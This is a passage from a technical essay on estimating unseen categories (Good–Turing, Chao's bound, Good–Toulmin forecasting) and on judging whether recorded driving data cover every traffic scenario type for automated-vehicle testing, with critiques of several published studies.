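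The recordings look the same on average in both worlds, although the second has twice as many unseen types. Capture–recapture estimates a total of 100 types in both. Chao's lower bound is also 100 in both, which is exactly the true total in the first world and less than the true total in the second, so the bound is correct in each.

A third car would help distinguish these two worlds, but other pairs of worlds would remain just as hard to tell apart. William Link showed in *Nonidentifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (2003) that the problem is general. If some animals are easier to catch than others, reasonable models of those differences can predict practically identical data from populations of substantially different sizes. Even with a very large sample, we then can't tell which model is right, so statisticians call the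 population size non-identifiable.

Extremely rare types make the number of unseen types even harder to estimate. The earlier example added a million types with a probability of one in a trillion each, and 99% of datasets with 10,000 segments would contain none of them. If the probabilities follow a power law with no cutoff, there are infinitely many types.

An upper limit therefore needs outside information, usually the assumed minimum probability mentioned earlier. If that minimum is 1/k, Orlitsky and colleagues report that the number of observations needed to estimate the total number of types to within a fixed fraction of k grows as k/log k. Dividing a limit on the missing mass by the minimum probability also gives a limit on the number of unseen types. If no type had a probability below one in a million, an estimated missing mass of 0.12% could contain at most 1,200 types, and the 0.21%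 at the top of the engineer's normal interval could contain at most 2,100. Combined with Chao's lower bound, this puts the number of unseen types between about 14 and 2,100. A minimum of one in ten million would raise the upper figure to 21,000, and the engineer cannot determine from the recordings which minimum to use.

### Predicting what more driving would find

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) separates how much one could discover from how much one will discover. The planner of a recording campaign can ask the second, easier question because the campaign has a finite length. Types with a probability of one in a trillion affect only the first, because the planner won't find them in another month of driving.

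I. J. Good and George Toulmin published a formula for the second in 1956. Let t be the number of new segments as a fraction of the old ones, and let λ again be a type's average number of appearances in the existing dataset. The type is new to the campaign if it was absent before, with probability about e^(−λ), and appears now, with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). Expanding the second factor as a power series gives

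e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)) = e^(−λ)(tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 − …)

Now e^(−λ)λ is the probability of seeing the type exactly once in the existing data, e^(−λ)λ²/2 the probability of seeing it exactly twice, and so on. Summing over all types therefore turns the series into one of expected frequency counts. With the actual counts in their place, the predicted number of new types is

tf1 − t²f2 + t³f3 − t⁴f4 + …

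For 5,000 more segments, t is 0.5 and the series gives 6 − 1.25 + 0.5 − 0.125, or about 5.1 new types. The 37 common types contribute less than a ten-thousandth. The first term, 6, is the number of new types the engineer would expect if the missing mass stayed at 0.12%. The other terms mainly correct for the missing mass shrinking as new types are found.

Until recently this prediction lacked a properly justified margin of error. Eriksson derived one for large samples by estimating the variance as the prediction plus t²f1 + t⁴f2 + t⁶f3 + …. For the engineer, the estimated variance is 8.5, which gives a standard error of 2.9 and a 95% interval from zero to about 11 new types. The interval is only approximate because there are so few rare types. Eriksson also proved that, for t up to 1, the Good–Toulmin formula's worst-case mean squared error is at most 1 + t times the smallest achievable,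 so no other method could do much better in the worst case.

The prediction extends what ecologists call a species accumulation curve, a graph of the number of types found against the amount of data. The engineer can calculate the earlier part of the curve from the existing recordings, as the average number of types in a random subset of each size. On average, 5,000 segments contain 52 types and 10,000 contain 60, and the forecast for 15,000 is 65, so successive batches of 5,000 add 52, 8 and 5 types. The slope of the curve at any point is the expected missing mass.

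### Beyond a doubling of the data

At t = 1, the powers of t no longer shrink, so every recorded type adds exactly 1 to the forecast if its number of recordings is odd and subtracts 1 if it is even. For the 37 common types, this is only noise. The noise grows rapidly above t = 1. At t = 1.1, a type with 500 recordings subtracts 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10^20, from the forecast.

The engineer could leave out the common types, but the series would still fail at a slightly larger t. For the 23 rare types, it gives 9 new types at t = 1, 4 at t = 2 and −63 at t = 3. The number of new types found can't fall with more driving, and it can't be negative. Cutting the series off after a fixed number of terms doesn't solve the problem in general. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that, for any such cut-off, the error remains large on some distributions however much data one has.

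Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted found a practical remedy in 1976, when they estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. They multiplied the terms by weights that fall towards zero, which reduces the influence of later terms. Orlitsky and colleagues explained why this works. Stopping the series after an even number of terms tends to give an error in the opposite direction from stopping after an odd number, so averaging over many randomly chosen stopping points cancels much of the error. The weight on each term is the probability that the random stopping point lies at or beyond it.

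Their best version draws the stopping point from a binomial distribution. For the engineer's data and t = 2, the first four terms get weights of 97%, 81%, 50% and 19%, and the forecast becomes 17 new types. The table compares this version with the unweighted series and with a curve, used in ecological software, that levels off at Chao's bound.

| Further segments | t | Series, rare types only | Smoothed series | Curve that levels off at Chao's bound |
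|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 5.1 | not needed | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9 | not needed | 8.1 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 4 | 17 | 11.7 |
| 30,000 | 3 | −63 | 23.5 | 13.2 |

The forecasts agree up to a doubling of the data and then diverge. The curve in the last column cannot predict more than 14.4 new types, and Schmitz and Rahmann regard it as reliable only when the new sample is smaller than the old one. The smoothed series has no ceiling, but it is very uncertain. Eriksson's variance formula gives a standard error of 14 types at t = 2 and 26 at t = 3, not counting any bias.

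Orlitsky and colleagues proved a limit on how far ahead any method can forecast discoveries. They measured the error as a fraction of the number of new observations, and showed that it can vanish for every possible distribution, as the dataset grows, only if t grows more slowly than log n. The smoothed series achieves this up to that limit. The proof relies on the difficulty of estimating the total number of types. If a method could forecast discoveries much further ahead, adding its forecast to the number of types already recorded would estimate the total more accurately than is mathematically possible.

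The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2 and that of a million is 13.8, so a hundred times as much data extends the horizon by only half. The horizon for the engineer's dataset is not necessarily 9.2, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies the logarithm. The theorem also measures error as a share of the number of new segments, so even a small percentage can be a large error for a dataset with few types. With 20,000 new segments, an error of 1% would be 200 types.

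Eriksson has since constructed weights that directly minimise a bound on the worst-case error. He tested 95% intervals around the resulting forecasts on eight distributions with 1,000 observations. At t = 5, the intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time for seven distributions and 78% for the eighth, where all types were equally likely. Intervals built the same way around the older smoothed series contained the true number between 0% and 90% of the time, because they ignore the series' bias. The newer weights are therefore the better choice for forecasting beyond a doubling.

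*UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the smoothed series for a different purpose, to help choose the worked examples, known as demonstrations, in a language model's prompt. Including a few demonstrations often improves the model's performance on a task, and the choice of examples affects the result. The researchers grouped candidate examples into clusters according to how the model represents them internally. For each possible set of examples, they counted how many clusters appeared once, twice and so on, and used the series to estimate how many more clusters a larger draw would reveal. They then added the estimated total of seen and unseen clusters as a bonus to existing selection rules.

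Using the series to choose ten demonstrations per prompt raised accuracy by up to 6.2% on tasks where the model has to identify what a user wants. The largest gain on a reasoning task was 12.5 percentage points, but with 40 test questions that is only five more correct answers. The series assumes a random sample, whereas the selection rule chooses examples deliberately. Because the series is used here to score variety, the accuracy gains provide little evidence about whether its forecasts are right.

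### Planning a recording campaign

The engineer can use the same counts to decide how much more to record. Chao and Colwell describe a method for calculating the effort needed to find a given share of the types in Chao's bound. For the engineer's 74.4 types, it gives:

| Target | Further segments | Further driving |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (67 types) | 7,900 | 22 hours |
| 95% (71 types) | 16,200 | 45 hours |
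| 100% (no singletons left) | 61,800 | 172 hours |

Finding the last 5% takes almost three times as much driving as finding the first 95%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that only 14.4 types are missing and that all are equally probable. Any additional types would be rarer and take longer to find, so a campaign that aims for a complete list has no reliable end date.

A target for the missing mass is easier to plan for. The slope of the Good–Toulmin forecast, calculated from the rare types, suggests that 14 more hours would reduce the missing mass from 0.12% to 0.09% and 28 more hours to 0.06%. After those 28 hours a car would still meet an unseen type about every 4.6 hours, compared with every 2.3 hours now. If that is too often, the engineer knows before sending out any cars that doubling the dataset won't be enough.

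These forecasts assume that the new driving resembles the old. A campaign in a snowier country could find many more types than the series predicts, which may be a good reason to go there. The order of the existing recordings can help show whether the assumption fails. Eriksson tested several forecasting methods on messages from a social network, and good results on shuffled messages did not carry over to the same messages in their true order. Eriksson suggests treating the first part of a dataset as the old sample and the rest as the new one. In a random order, the second half of the engineer's dataset would add about 8 types, give or take 4. If it added 20 in the order it was recorded, the engineer should not rely on a forecast of 5 new types for the next 5,000 segments.

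## Can recorded driving show that every type of traffic scenario has been found?

Developers can't drive enough kilometres to prove an automated vehicle safe from accident statistics alone, so they also test it on one type of traffic scenario at a time, often in simulation. This requires a list of types, and *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) says the list must cover the entire range of scenarios. A developer who could show that the list was complete would know when to stop recording. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries, and none reported an established method for deciding when the scenarios were sufficient. Two described a "data saturation" criterion, under which the company collects data until the vehicle's behaviour stays consistent with expectations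 as the mileage grows.

### Scenario types as coupons

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, proposed a stopping rule that uses the coupon collector's problem. A familiar version of the problem is to work out how many packets of football stickers a collector needs to buy to complete an album, if each packet contains one random sticker. Hauer and colleagues treat each scenario type, such as "lane change" or "cut-in", as a sticker, and each recorded scenario as a packet.

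Unlike a sticker collector filling an album, an engineer doesn't know how many types there are to find. Hauer and colleagues therefore add one hypothetical unseen type and give it a probability, p_new, that the engineer chooses. They scale down the observed frequencies of the known types so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, including the hypothetical one, and records the number of draws. It repeats the simulation at least 1,000 times, continuing until the average number of draws is accurate to about 1%.

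The required sample size, S, is the number of draws within which a chosen share τ of the simulations found every type. If the engineer has more than S recordings and none contains the hypothetical type, Hauer and colleagues consider the list complete, except for types less probable than p_new.

They tried the method on four distributions of scenario types. Three were fictional. The fourth had six types of city driving and came from data the US Department of Transportation collected. The table gives the number of samples required for τ = 95%.

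| Distribution | Rarest known type | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 15 types | 2.5% | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, 45 types | 0.3% | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, 6 types (real data) | 0.19% | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, 30 types | 0.01% | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| ln 20 / p_new | – | 2,996 | 29,957 | 299,573 |

The last row is the rule of three, and most of the simulated figures are close to it. A type with probability p is absent from S independent samples with a probability of about e^(−pS). The probability that no type is absent is therefore roughly the product, over all types, of

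1 − e^(−pS)

If p_new is much smaller than every other probability, the other types will almost certainly have appeared long before the hypothetical one, so their factors are practically 1. For τ = 95%, this leaves 1 − e^(−p_new × S) = 0.95, which gives S = ln 20 / p_new. For τ = 99%, the formula becomes S = ln 100 / p_new. With p_new = 0.0001, that gives S = 46,052, compared with 46,561 in the simulation of the 45 motorway types.

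Two of the table's entries are 11% above the formula's value. Both are about 333,000 and come from simulations of the motorway distributions with p_new = 0.00001. Motorway types that are hundreds of times more common than the hypothetical one can't delay the collection by that much, so the error is probably in the simulation.

### Known types can fail the test

The simulation and the rule of three differ most for the 30 city types. For a hypothetical type with a probability of 0.001, the rule of three gives about 3,000 samples, but the simulation gives 46,007. The difference comes from the rarest types already on the list. If five known types have a probability of 0.0001 each, the simulation requires all five to appear, and the formula gives almost exactly 46,007 samples.

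Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the time needed to find the known types is of limited interest, since the engineer has already found them. Yet their simulation keeps the known types when it adds the hypothetical new one. In the running example of 10,000 segments, the required sample at p_new = 0.001 is about 54,600 segments, or 152 hours of driving. Only about one in 22,000 datasets of 10,000 segments would miss a type with that probability. Nearly all the additional driving would go towards finding the 12 singletons again.

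A dataset with even one singleton can't pass. The simulation assigns a singleton a probability of 1/n, and finding a type that rare with 95% confidence takes about 3n samples. To pass at τ = 95%, a dataset needs at least three recordings of its rarest type, and at τ = 99% it needs at least five. The rule therefore checks both whether one type is missing and whether the known types are well represented. An engineer may want both checks, but can't tell from a failure which one caused it.

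The experiments also can't show whether the rule finds missing types. The 15-type motorway distribution is meant to represent what is known after 1,000 samples, and the 45-type distribution what is known after 50,000. Each of the 30 added types has a probability of at least 0.3%, so together they make up at least 9% of driving. The chance that 1,000 independent samples would contain none of them is at most 0.91^1000, or about one in 10^41. Hauer and colleagues concede that their handmade distributions could be far from reality.

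### What the 99% refers to

The 45-type distribution has 50,000 samples, more than the required 46,561. Hauer and colleagues conclude that "with a probability of 99%" no new type with a probability of 0.0001 or higher exists. But the simulation only calculates how likely the samples are to contain such a type if it exists.

The probability that an unseen scenario type exists depends partly on how plausible the type was before the recording began. If a type has a probability of 0.0001 per sample, about 0.7% of datasets with 50,000 samples will lack it. Suppose an engineer initially considered it equally likely that such a type existed or not. After 50,000 samples without it, the probability that it exists is also about 0.7%, so 99% confidence that it doesn't exist is justified. But if police reports had already made the engineer 99% sure that horses get onto the motorway about this often,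 the probability would still be 40% after 50,000 samples without a horse.

The calculation also adds only one new type, although the conclusion covers every possible one. If there were 100 types with a probability of 0.0001 each, 50,000 samples would have a 49% chance of missing at least one. Painsky's limit, mentioned earlier, avoids this problem because it applies to all unseen types at once.

Even a correct statement about types above p_new would leave out the combined probability of the types below it. In the earlier example, the 10,000 rare types each have a probability of one in a million, far below p_new = 0.0001, so none of the types the rule covers are missing. After 50,000 segments, however, the missing mass is still about 0.95%.

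This dataset would fail the simulation's test because it would contain about 476 singletons. The test would require about 457,000 segments, but a dataset of that size would contain nearly 2,900 singletons, and the requirement would have risen to about 5 million segments. The engineer would learn that the dataset was inadequate, but not how much of the world it had missed. Good–Turing estimates that share directly from the original data as 476/50,000, or 0.95%.

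For the 45 motorway types, Good–Turing estimates the missing mass as zero, because even the rarest type has about 150 recordings. The Poisson interval puts the total probability of all unseen types below 0.0074%. An engineer who prefers a guarantee can split the 50,000 samples randomly in half. Because every type has about 150 recordings or more, the second half would almost certainly contain no type that was absent from the first. The rule of three then limits the missing mass to 0.012% with 95% confidence, or 0.018% with 99%. The 95% limit covers all unseen types together, yet it is nearly as low as the 0.01% limit that Hauer and colleagues use for a single unseen type. Like the coupon rule, the split requires independent samples, but it doesn't require choosing p_new in advance, which Hauer and colleagues admit is difficult.

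Engineers can separately measure whether they have enough recordings of each known type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to deployed machine-learning systems, extends the missing mass to types with fewer recordings than a chosen minimum.

### Learned catalogues with no room for new types

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the coupon rule to highD, a public dataset of traffic that drones filmed on German motorways. Each scenario lasts three seconds and describes the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. The training set contained 9,841 scenarios.

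Instead of writing a list of types, Roßberg and colleagues had a neural network learn one. The network compresses each scenario into 64 numbers and compares these with a catalogue of typical scenarios, each also represented by 64 numbers. The scenario is then assigned to the nearest entry, which serves as its type. During training, the entries move towards the scenarios they represent. The researchers chose the size of the catalogue in advance and tried 64, 128 and 256 entries, although the network used only 253 of the 256. The required samples for τ = 95% were:

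| Learned types | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

At p_new = 0.001, the larger catalogues need eight or nine times as many samples. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that the number of types matters, since finer catalogues contain rarer types. They think this contradicts Hauer and colleagues, who found almost no difference between 15 and 45 types. But Hauer and colleagues' result applied only where p_new was the smallest probability, and their 30 city types had already shown that it doesn't hold otherwise.

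One or two singletons could explain the entire increase. With 9,841 scenarios, one singleton means about 29,500 samples are required, close to the 29,986 for 128 types, and two mean about 36,000, close to the 35,773 for 253 types. If so, assigning one or two scenarios to different types would have changed the required number by thousands of samples.

Another reason Roßberg and colleagues describe their results as approximations is that they stopped the simulation at 100,000 repetitions, although they had calculated that it would need trillions. The trillions probably come from setting the permitted error at 0.01 of a sample, whereas Hauer and colleagues had used 1% of the average. With a permitted error of 1% of the average, about 38,000 repetitions are enough when one rare type dominates. The results for p_new = 0.00001 are also within about 1% of the formula's 299,573, so stopping at 100,000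 seems to have had little effect on accuracy.

A more serious problem is that the network assigns every scenario to the nearest entry in the catalogue, however far away that is. If a drone filmed a car driving the wrong way down the motorway, the network would assign it to whichever known type it resembled most. No recording can be classed as a new type, so the absence of new types is no evidence that the catalogue is complete. Good–Turing would fail here too, because the types seen only once would reflect how the network divided up the training data. Hauer and colleagues noticed the same difficulty with their six city types, which researchers had defined by hand before sorting the data into them.

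The catalogues seem to fit new recordings poorly. When the network reconstructed scenarios from their assigned types, the average error for each of the three catalogues was more than ten times as large on 4,217 test scenarios as on the training scenarios. The method still counted the test scenarios as known types. *Open-set Recognition based on the Combination of Deep Learning and Ensemble Method* (2021) describes a classifier that can decide that a traffic scenario belongs to none of the known classes. Such a classifier could allow a catalogue to record new types.

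The training data also don't reflect how often each scenario type occurs on the road. Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that vehicles keeping their lane, moving left and moving right appeared about equally often. An engineer therefore can't convert the 35,773 samples into hours of ordinary driving.

A follow-up study, *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data and their Domain-Knowledge-Guided Clustering* (Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether scenarios keep their learned type when nothing important changes. The researchers added a distant vehicle that had no influence on the car being studied to 50 motorway scenarios. Only 6.8% of the altered scenarios kept their type. When the researchers also trained the network to recognise the car's manoeuvre and which other vehicles affected it, the figure rose to 56.8%. A type that appears only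 once in such a catalogue may therefore be an ordinary lane change with an unusual car in the background.

### How well do the data describe one manoeuvre?

de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, divide completeness into three questions. The first is whether the data contain every class of scenario, which they identify as the unseen species problem and leave to future work. They also leave open whether the data show the full variety within each class. Their method addresses the remaining question, which is how well the data describe the individual activities that make up a scenario, such as braking or changing lanes. In the species analogy, they compare this to having a complete view of an animal's limbs or organs.

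They describe each braking manoeuvre by its average deceleration, the total change in speed and the final speed. The recorded manoeuvres are then points in a three-dimensional space. Placing a small bell-shaped curve on each point and averaging the curves gives an estimate f̂ of the true probability density f. De Gelder and colleagues measure completeness by the expected error of this estimate:

E ∫ (f(x) − f̂(x))² dx

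A smaller error means more complete data. Since f is unknown, they use a standard approximation of the error, which has two parts. The first part comes from detail that the curves smooth away, and it grows as the curves get wider. The second comes from random variation, and it shrinks as the curves get wider or the amount of data increases. The first part still depends on the shape of f, so they use the shape of f̂ instead.

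De Gelder and colleagues applied this to about 2,800 braking manoeuvres, excluding full stops, from 60 hours of driving by 20 people. They estimated that they needed 28,000 manoeuvres for a target error of 0.003, or about 800 if they assumed that average deceleration was independent of the two speeds. The dataset was therefore a tenth of the necessary size without this assumption and more than large enough with it. The researchers justified the assumption by a fairly low correlation.

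They suggest a stricter target of about 0.001 for analysing unusual manoeuvres accurately. Extending their fitted curves to that target gives about 54,000 manoeuvres with the independence assumption and nearly 13 million without it. At the rate in their data, recording 13 million manoeuvres would take more than 270,000 hours of driving. These figures are far beyond the range of the data, so they show only roughly how quickly the requirement grows.

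The measure is also not very sensitive to rare behaviour. It squares the difference between the densities, so completely missing a kind of braking that is a hundred times less common than another adds only a ten-thousandth as much error per unit of parameter space. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that someone may care less about exact likelihoods than about which values are possible. That is closer to what the engineer wants to know, and a small density error isn't enough to establish it.

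### Coverage and completeness

A developer with a fixed list of scenario classes can measure how much of it the recordings contain. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) did this with 1,104 hours of simulated city driving, divided into 113,767 segments. Classes were defined by combining features such as the type of junction, the weather and the presence of pedestrians. The first 12,233 segments contained every class on a short list that described only the road and the vehicle's relation to it. The whole dataset contained only 26% of the classes on the full list, with 3,702 combinations missing.

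Neither percentage estimates the missing mass. Some of the 3,702 combinations may be extremely rare or even impossible, since the method doesn't check that each could occur on a road. On a list of intermediate length, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained three-quarters of the segments. The missing mass can therefore be small even when coverage of a long list is low. It can also be large when a short list is fully covered, because the calculation excludes situations that aren't on the list.

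de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, proposed four ways to measure coverage and tested them on highD. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the one under study and found more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a vehicle ahead slowing down or another vehicle cutting in.

One metric measures how well the scenarios cover the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the automated system is meant to operate. It tags relevant features of those conditions and counts how often each tag appears in each category. With 18 tags, there were at least ten scenarios for each of the 180 combinations of tag and category. The other three metrics measure how much of the recordings the categories account for. One counts the moments that belong to at least one scenario, another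 counts the nearby vehicles that take part in one, and the third measures the share of time those vehicles spend in one.

The ten categories covered about 75% of the moments. In the other 25%, either no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything on the list. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under study) raised coverage to 100% without any new recordings. The 25% gap showed what the list had left out, but the 100% is much less informative. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a list with only two categories, motorway driving and all other driving, would also score 100%. Detecting scenarios that aren't there would also raise the score.

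They distinguish coverage from completeness, by which they mean whether any relevant details are missing. A database could have recordings of every category and still lack the path of an important vehicle. They leave the measurement of completeness to future research. They also note that the ODD may not include every condition a vehicle meets, so even a perfect score against it would not show whether the vehicle can handle real driving conditions.

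*Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) defines coverage as a measurable share of a predefined set or operational design domain (ODD), but treats completeness as a yes-or-no property of the list of scenario types. A list is sufficiently complete for a particular use if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations.

No percentage can establish that the list of scenario types is complete, so they build a structured argument. They divide the claim of completeness into smaller claims, for instance that the list includes every basic relation between two road users. For each smaller claim, they state the opposite and look for evidence of it. Some evidence comes from expert knowledge. If a system's radar can't detect colour, for example, a list for that system doesn't need to distinguish vehicles by colour. Other evidence comes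 from recordings, which could contain a situation that nobody had thought of.

Glasmacher and colleagues tested the claim about basic relations on inD, a dataset of 13,499 road users' paths through four German intersections. They found 59,253 basic scenarios, such as one vehicle following another, and every second of the recordings fit at least one type on their list. This test could have failed, unlike those of the learned catalogues, because they wrote a rule for each type and avoided catch-all categories such as "non-vehicles". If they had fixed the rules before seeing the data and the paths were independent, the rule of three would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than one path in 4,500 contains a moment that fits no type.

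Glasmacher and colleagues acknowledge that inD is far from complete for any reasonable ODD. They also acknowledge that they assume a system that responds only to how other road users move, and that they ignore perception problems such as glare. Because new kinds of road user can appear, they recommend repeating the comparison regularly.

They also plotted the number of types found against the amount of data, and the curve flattened. They write that a developer needs to know how probable the scenarios are and how much confidence the safety argument requires to decide whether the curve is flat enough. The Good–Turing estimate would show how steeply it is still rising.

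## How much does the answer depend on what counts as one condition?

The Good–Turing estimate and the number of recorded types both depend on how the engineer divides events into types. A cut-in in the rain may be a singleton if the engineer distinguishes rain, but one of 500 ordinary cut-ins otherwise.

### Splitting and merging types

Suppose the engineer splits the types into narrower ones, such as dry and wet versions of each. Segments that had different types still have different types after the split, so a segment that was alone in its type stays alone. The split can create singletons but cannot remove any, so the estimate f1/n can only rise or stay the same.

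Splitting a type also can only raise the true missing mass or leave it unchanged. A future situation whose type has no recordings is still new after the split, because its narrower type has no recordings either. Other situations may become new, such as a wet cut-in when every recorded cut-in was dry. Merging types reverses a split, so it can only lower the missing mass and the number of singletons or leave them unchanged.

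The estimate is correct but useless when types are defined as broadly or as narrowly as possible. If the engineer puts all driving into a single type, there are no singletons, and both the estimate and the true missing mass are zero. If the engineer makes the exact date and time part of the type, every segment is a singleton and the estimate is 1, which is correct because the next segment is certain to have a new date and time.

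A dataset of 20 segments shows what happens in between:

| Manoeuvre | Dry, day | Dry, night | Rain, day | Rain, night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Lane change | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Cut-in | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The estimate depends on which columns the engineer keeps apart:

| Types defined by | Types recorded | Singletons | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
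| Manoeuvre | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Manoeuvre and weather | 6 | 2 | 10% |
| Manoeuvre, weather and lighting | 9 | 5 | 25% |
| All of these and the time of recording | 20 | 20 | 100% |

Splitting a type can reduce Chao's lower bound on the number of unseen types, even though it can't reduce the true number. If the engineer with 10,000 segments splits a type with 25 recordings into one with 23 and one with 2, f2 rises from 5 to 6 while f1 stays at 12. The bound then falls from 14.4 to 12.

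A developer can get a low missing mass by merging types, without any more driving. The engineer should therefore fix the partition before counting. The 95% confidence from the random split also depends on this. It no longer holds if the engineer looks at the second half of the data, finds an unfamiliar type and decides that it is a variant of a known one.

### Blind-spot mass

One recording of a type may not be enough to train or test a system on it. For a chosen minimum of τ recordings per type, *Blind-Spot Mass* therefore defines

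B(τ) = Σ pⱼ over all types with Nⱼ < τ

When τ = 1, B(τ) is the missing mass. Splitting a type can also raise B(τ) but never lower it, because no part of a type can have more recordings than the whole.

The researchers applied the measure to data from wearable motion sensors, which software uses to recognise what the wearer is doing. Their in-house dataset has 1,674 windows, or short stretches of sensor data, covering 12 activities such as walking, climbing stairs and falling. They also used 1,533 five-second windows from two people in PAMAP2, a public benchmark.

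The PAMAP2 data contained 14 types when defined by activity alone. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor, in six bins, raised the number to 44, and adding three levels of movement energy raised it to 78. The blind share estimated by B(τ) rose with each refinement.

To compare two fields, the researchers divided the in-house data into finer bins for tilt and movement, and sorted 275 hospital admissions from a demonstration subset of the MIMIC-IV database by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. At τ = 5, the blind share was 94.9% in both datasets. The researchers concluded that most of what a deployed system encounters belongs to poorly supported types, and that this is true of machine learning in general rather than of one application.

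The paper's stated method calculates these figures from raw frequencies, although the paper presents them as Good–Turing estimates. The blind share at τ = 5 is the share of recordings that belong to types with one to four recordings. Raw frequencies assign zero probability to unseen types, so at τ = 1 the method gives a blind share of zero for every dataset.

The correction is easy. Adding up Turing's estimates for the types seen 0, 1, 2 and so on up to τ − 1 times gives

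(f1 + 2f2 + … + τfτ) / n

This is the share of recordings in types with τ recordings or fewer, so the Good–Turing estimate for τ = 5 equals the raw figure for τ = 6. The 94.9% is therefore, if anything, too low for the types the researchers chose. For the engineer's 10,000 segments, the correction raises the estimate at τ = 1 from zero to 0.12%. At τ = 5, the blind share stays at 0.42% because no type has exactly five recordings.

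The choice of bins matters far more. A blind type accounts for at most τ − 1 recordings, so with K recorded types the raw blind share cannot exceed K(τ − 1)/n. For the 12 in-house activities and τ = 5, the limit is 48 windows out of 1,674, or 3%. The finer bins gave 94.9%, so they must have divided the same windows into at least 397 types. The PAMAP2 data, with 78 types, could not have exceeded about 20%.

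The hospital figure corresponds to 261 of the 275 admissions, spread over at least 66 diagnosis codes. Using shorter codes would have merged some of those codes, which could have lowered the figure but not raised it. Since the researchers could have obtained a wide range of percentages in either field, the agreement to a tenth of a percentage point is not evidence of a general law.

The PAMAP2 results have further weaknesses. Neighbouring windows overlap by half, so one brief movement can count as two recordings. The researchers also set the energy bins from the data, and the top bin ends at the highest energy recorded, so a more vigorous movement has no bin.

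Two of the same researchers obtained very different numbers from a larger dataset. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, studied the purchasing records of a multinational company to see where an AI agent could take over. The log contains about 1.6 million events, such as the receipt of an invoice. They defined the types in three ways and also counted pairs made up of a type and the action that followed it:

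| Types defined by | Types | Blind share, τ = 200 | Blind share, τ = 1,000 | Blind share of pairs, τ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 42 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Activity, item type and invoice rule | 190 | 0.2% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| All of these, value, and human or system | 668 | 1.1% | 4.6% | 12.5% |

The blind share again rises with every split, but even with the finest 668 types, only 4.6% falls in types with fewer than a thousand recordings. At τ = 5, the blind share for these types could not exceed 0.17%. Splitting further by pairing each type with the next action nearly triples the 4.6%. Pal and Bhattacharya consider the pairs more relevant because an agent has to choose an action as well as recognise a situation.

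The definition of blind-spot mass is still useful, particularly for deciding what to record next. With a minimum of 150 windows per activity, the in-house data covers walking adequately (307 windows) but not stairs or falls (122 to 144 each). The researchers also weight each activity by the harm an error could do, so missing a fall counts for more than missing a step. The cut-off is abrupt, though, because with a minimum of 120 none of these activities would count as a blind spot.

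*Blind-Spot Mass* also uses the measure to derive what it calls a ceiling on accuracy:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on supported types + B × accuracy on blind types

This equation is always true, but it limits accuracy only if the system does badly on the blind types. A model that has learned to recognise walking from hundreds of windows may also recognise it at a sensor angle that appears in only three windows. If 95% of the windows were blind and the model classified 90% of those and all of the others correctly, its overall accuracy would be 90.5%.

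### Measuring distance instead of sorting into types

Bins also separate values that are nearly the same. If the engineer sorts cut-ins by the gap they leave, with a boundary at 10 metres, gaps of 9.9 and 10.1 metres belong to different types, while gaps of 10.1 and 19.9 metres belong to the same one.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) uses distance instead of boundaries between conditions. A new observation counts as missed if it is farther than a chosen distance r from every observation in the dataset. One example is the probability that lightning will strike more than a given distance from all previously recorded strikes.

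The hold-out argument still works. The estimate is the share of observations that are more than r away from every other observation. Suppose five cut-ins left gaps of 8, 10, 11, 19 and 30 metres. With r = 2 metres, the last two are isolated, so the estimate is 40%. With r = 10 metres, only the last is isolated, so the estimate is 20%. Increasing r has the same effect as merging types.

Observations can't be sorted into types by whether they are within r of each other. With r = 2 metres, the 8-metre and 11-metre gaps are both close to the 10-metre gap but not to each other. Proofs that rely on counting the recordings of each type therefore don't apply. Maurer nevertheless showed that the estimate is at most 1/n too high on average, as in the ordinary case, and that its typical error is at most √(7/n) for any distribution. For 10,000 segments, the typical error is therefore at most 2.6 percentage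 points.

The random split gives a tighter guarantee here too. If ten of the 5,000 segments in the second half are farther than r from every segment in the first half, the limit is 0.34%, the same as for types.

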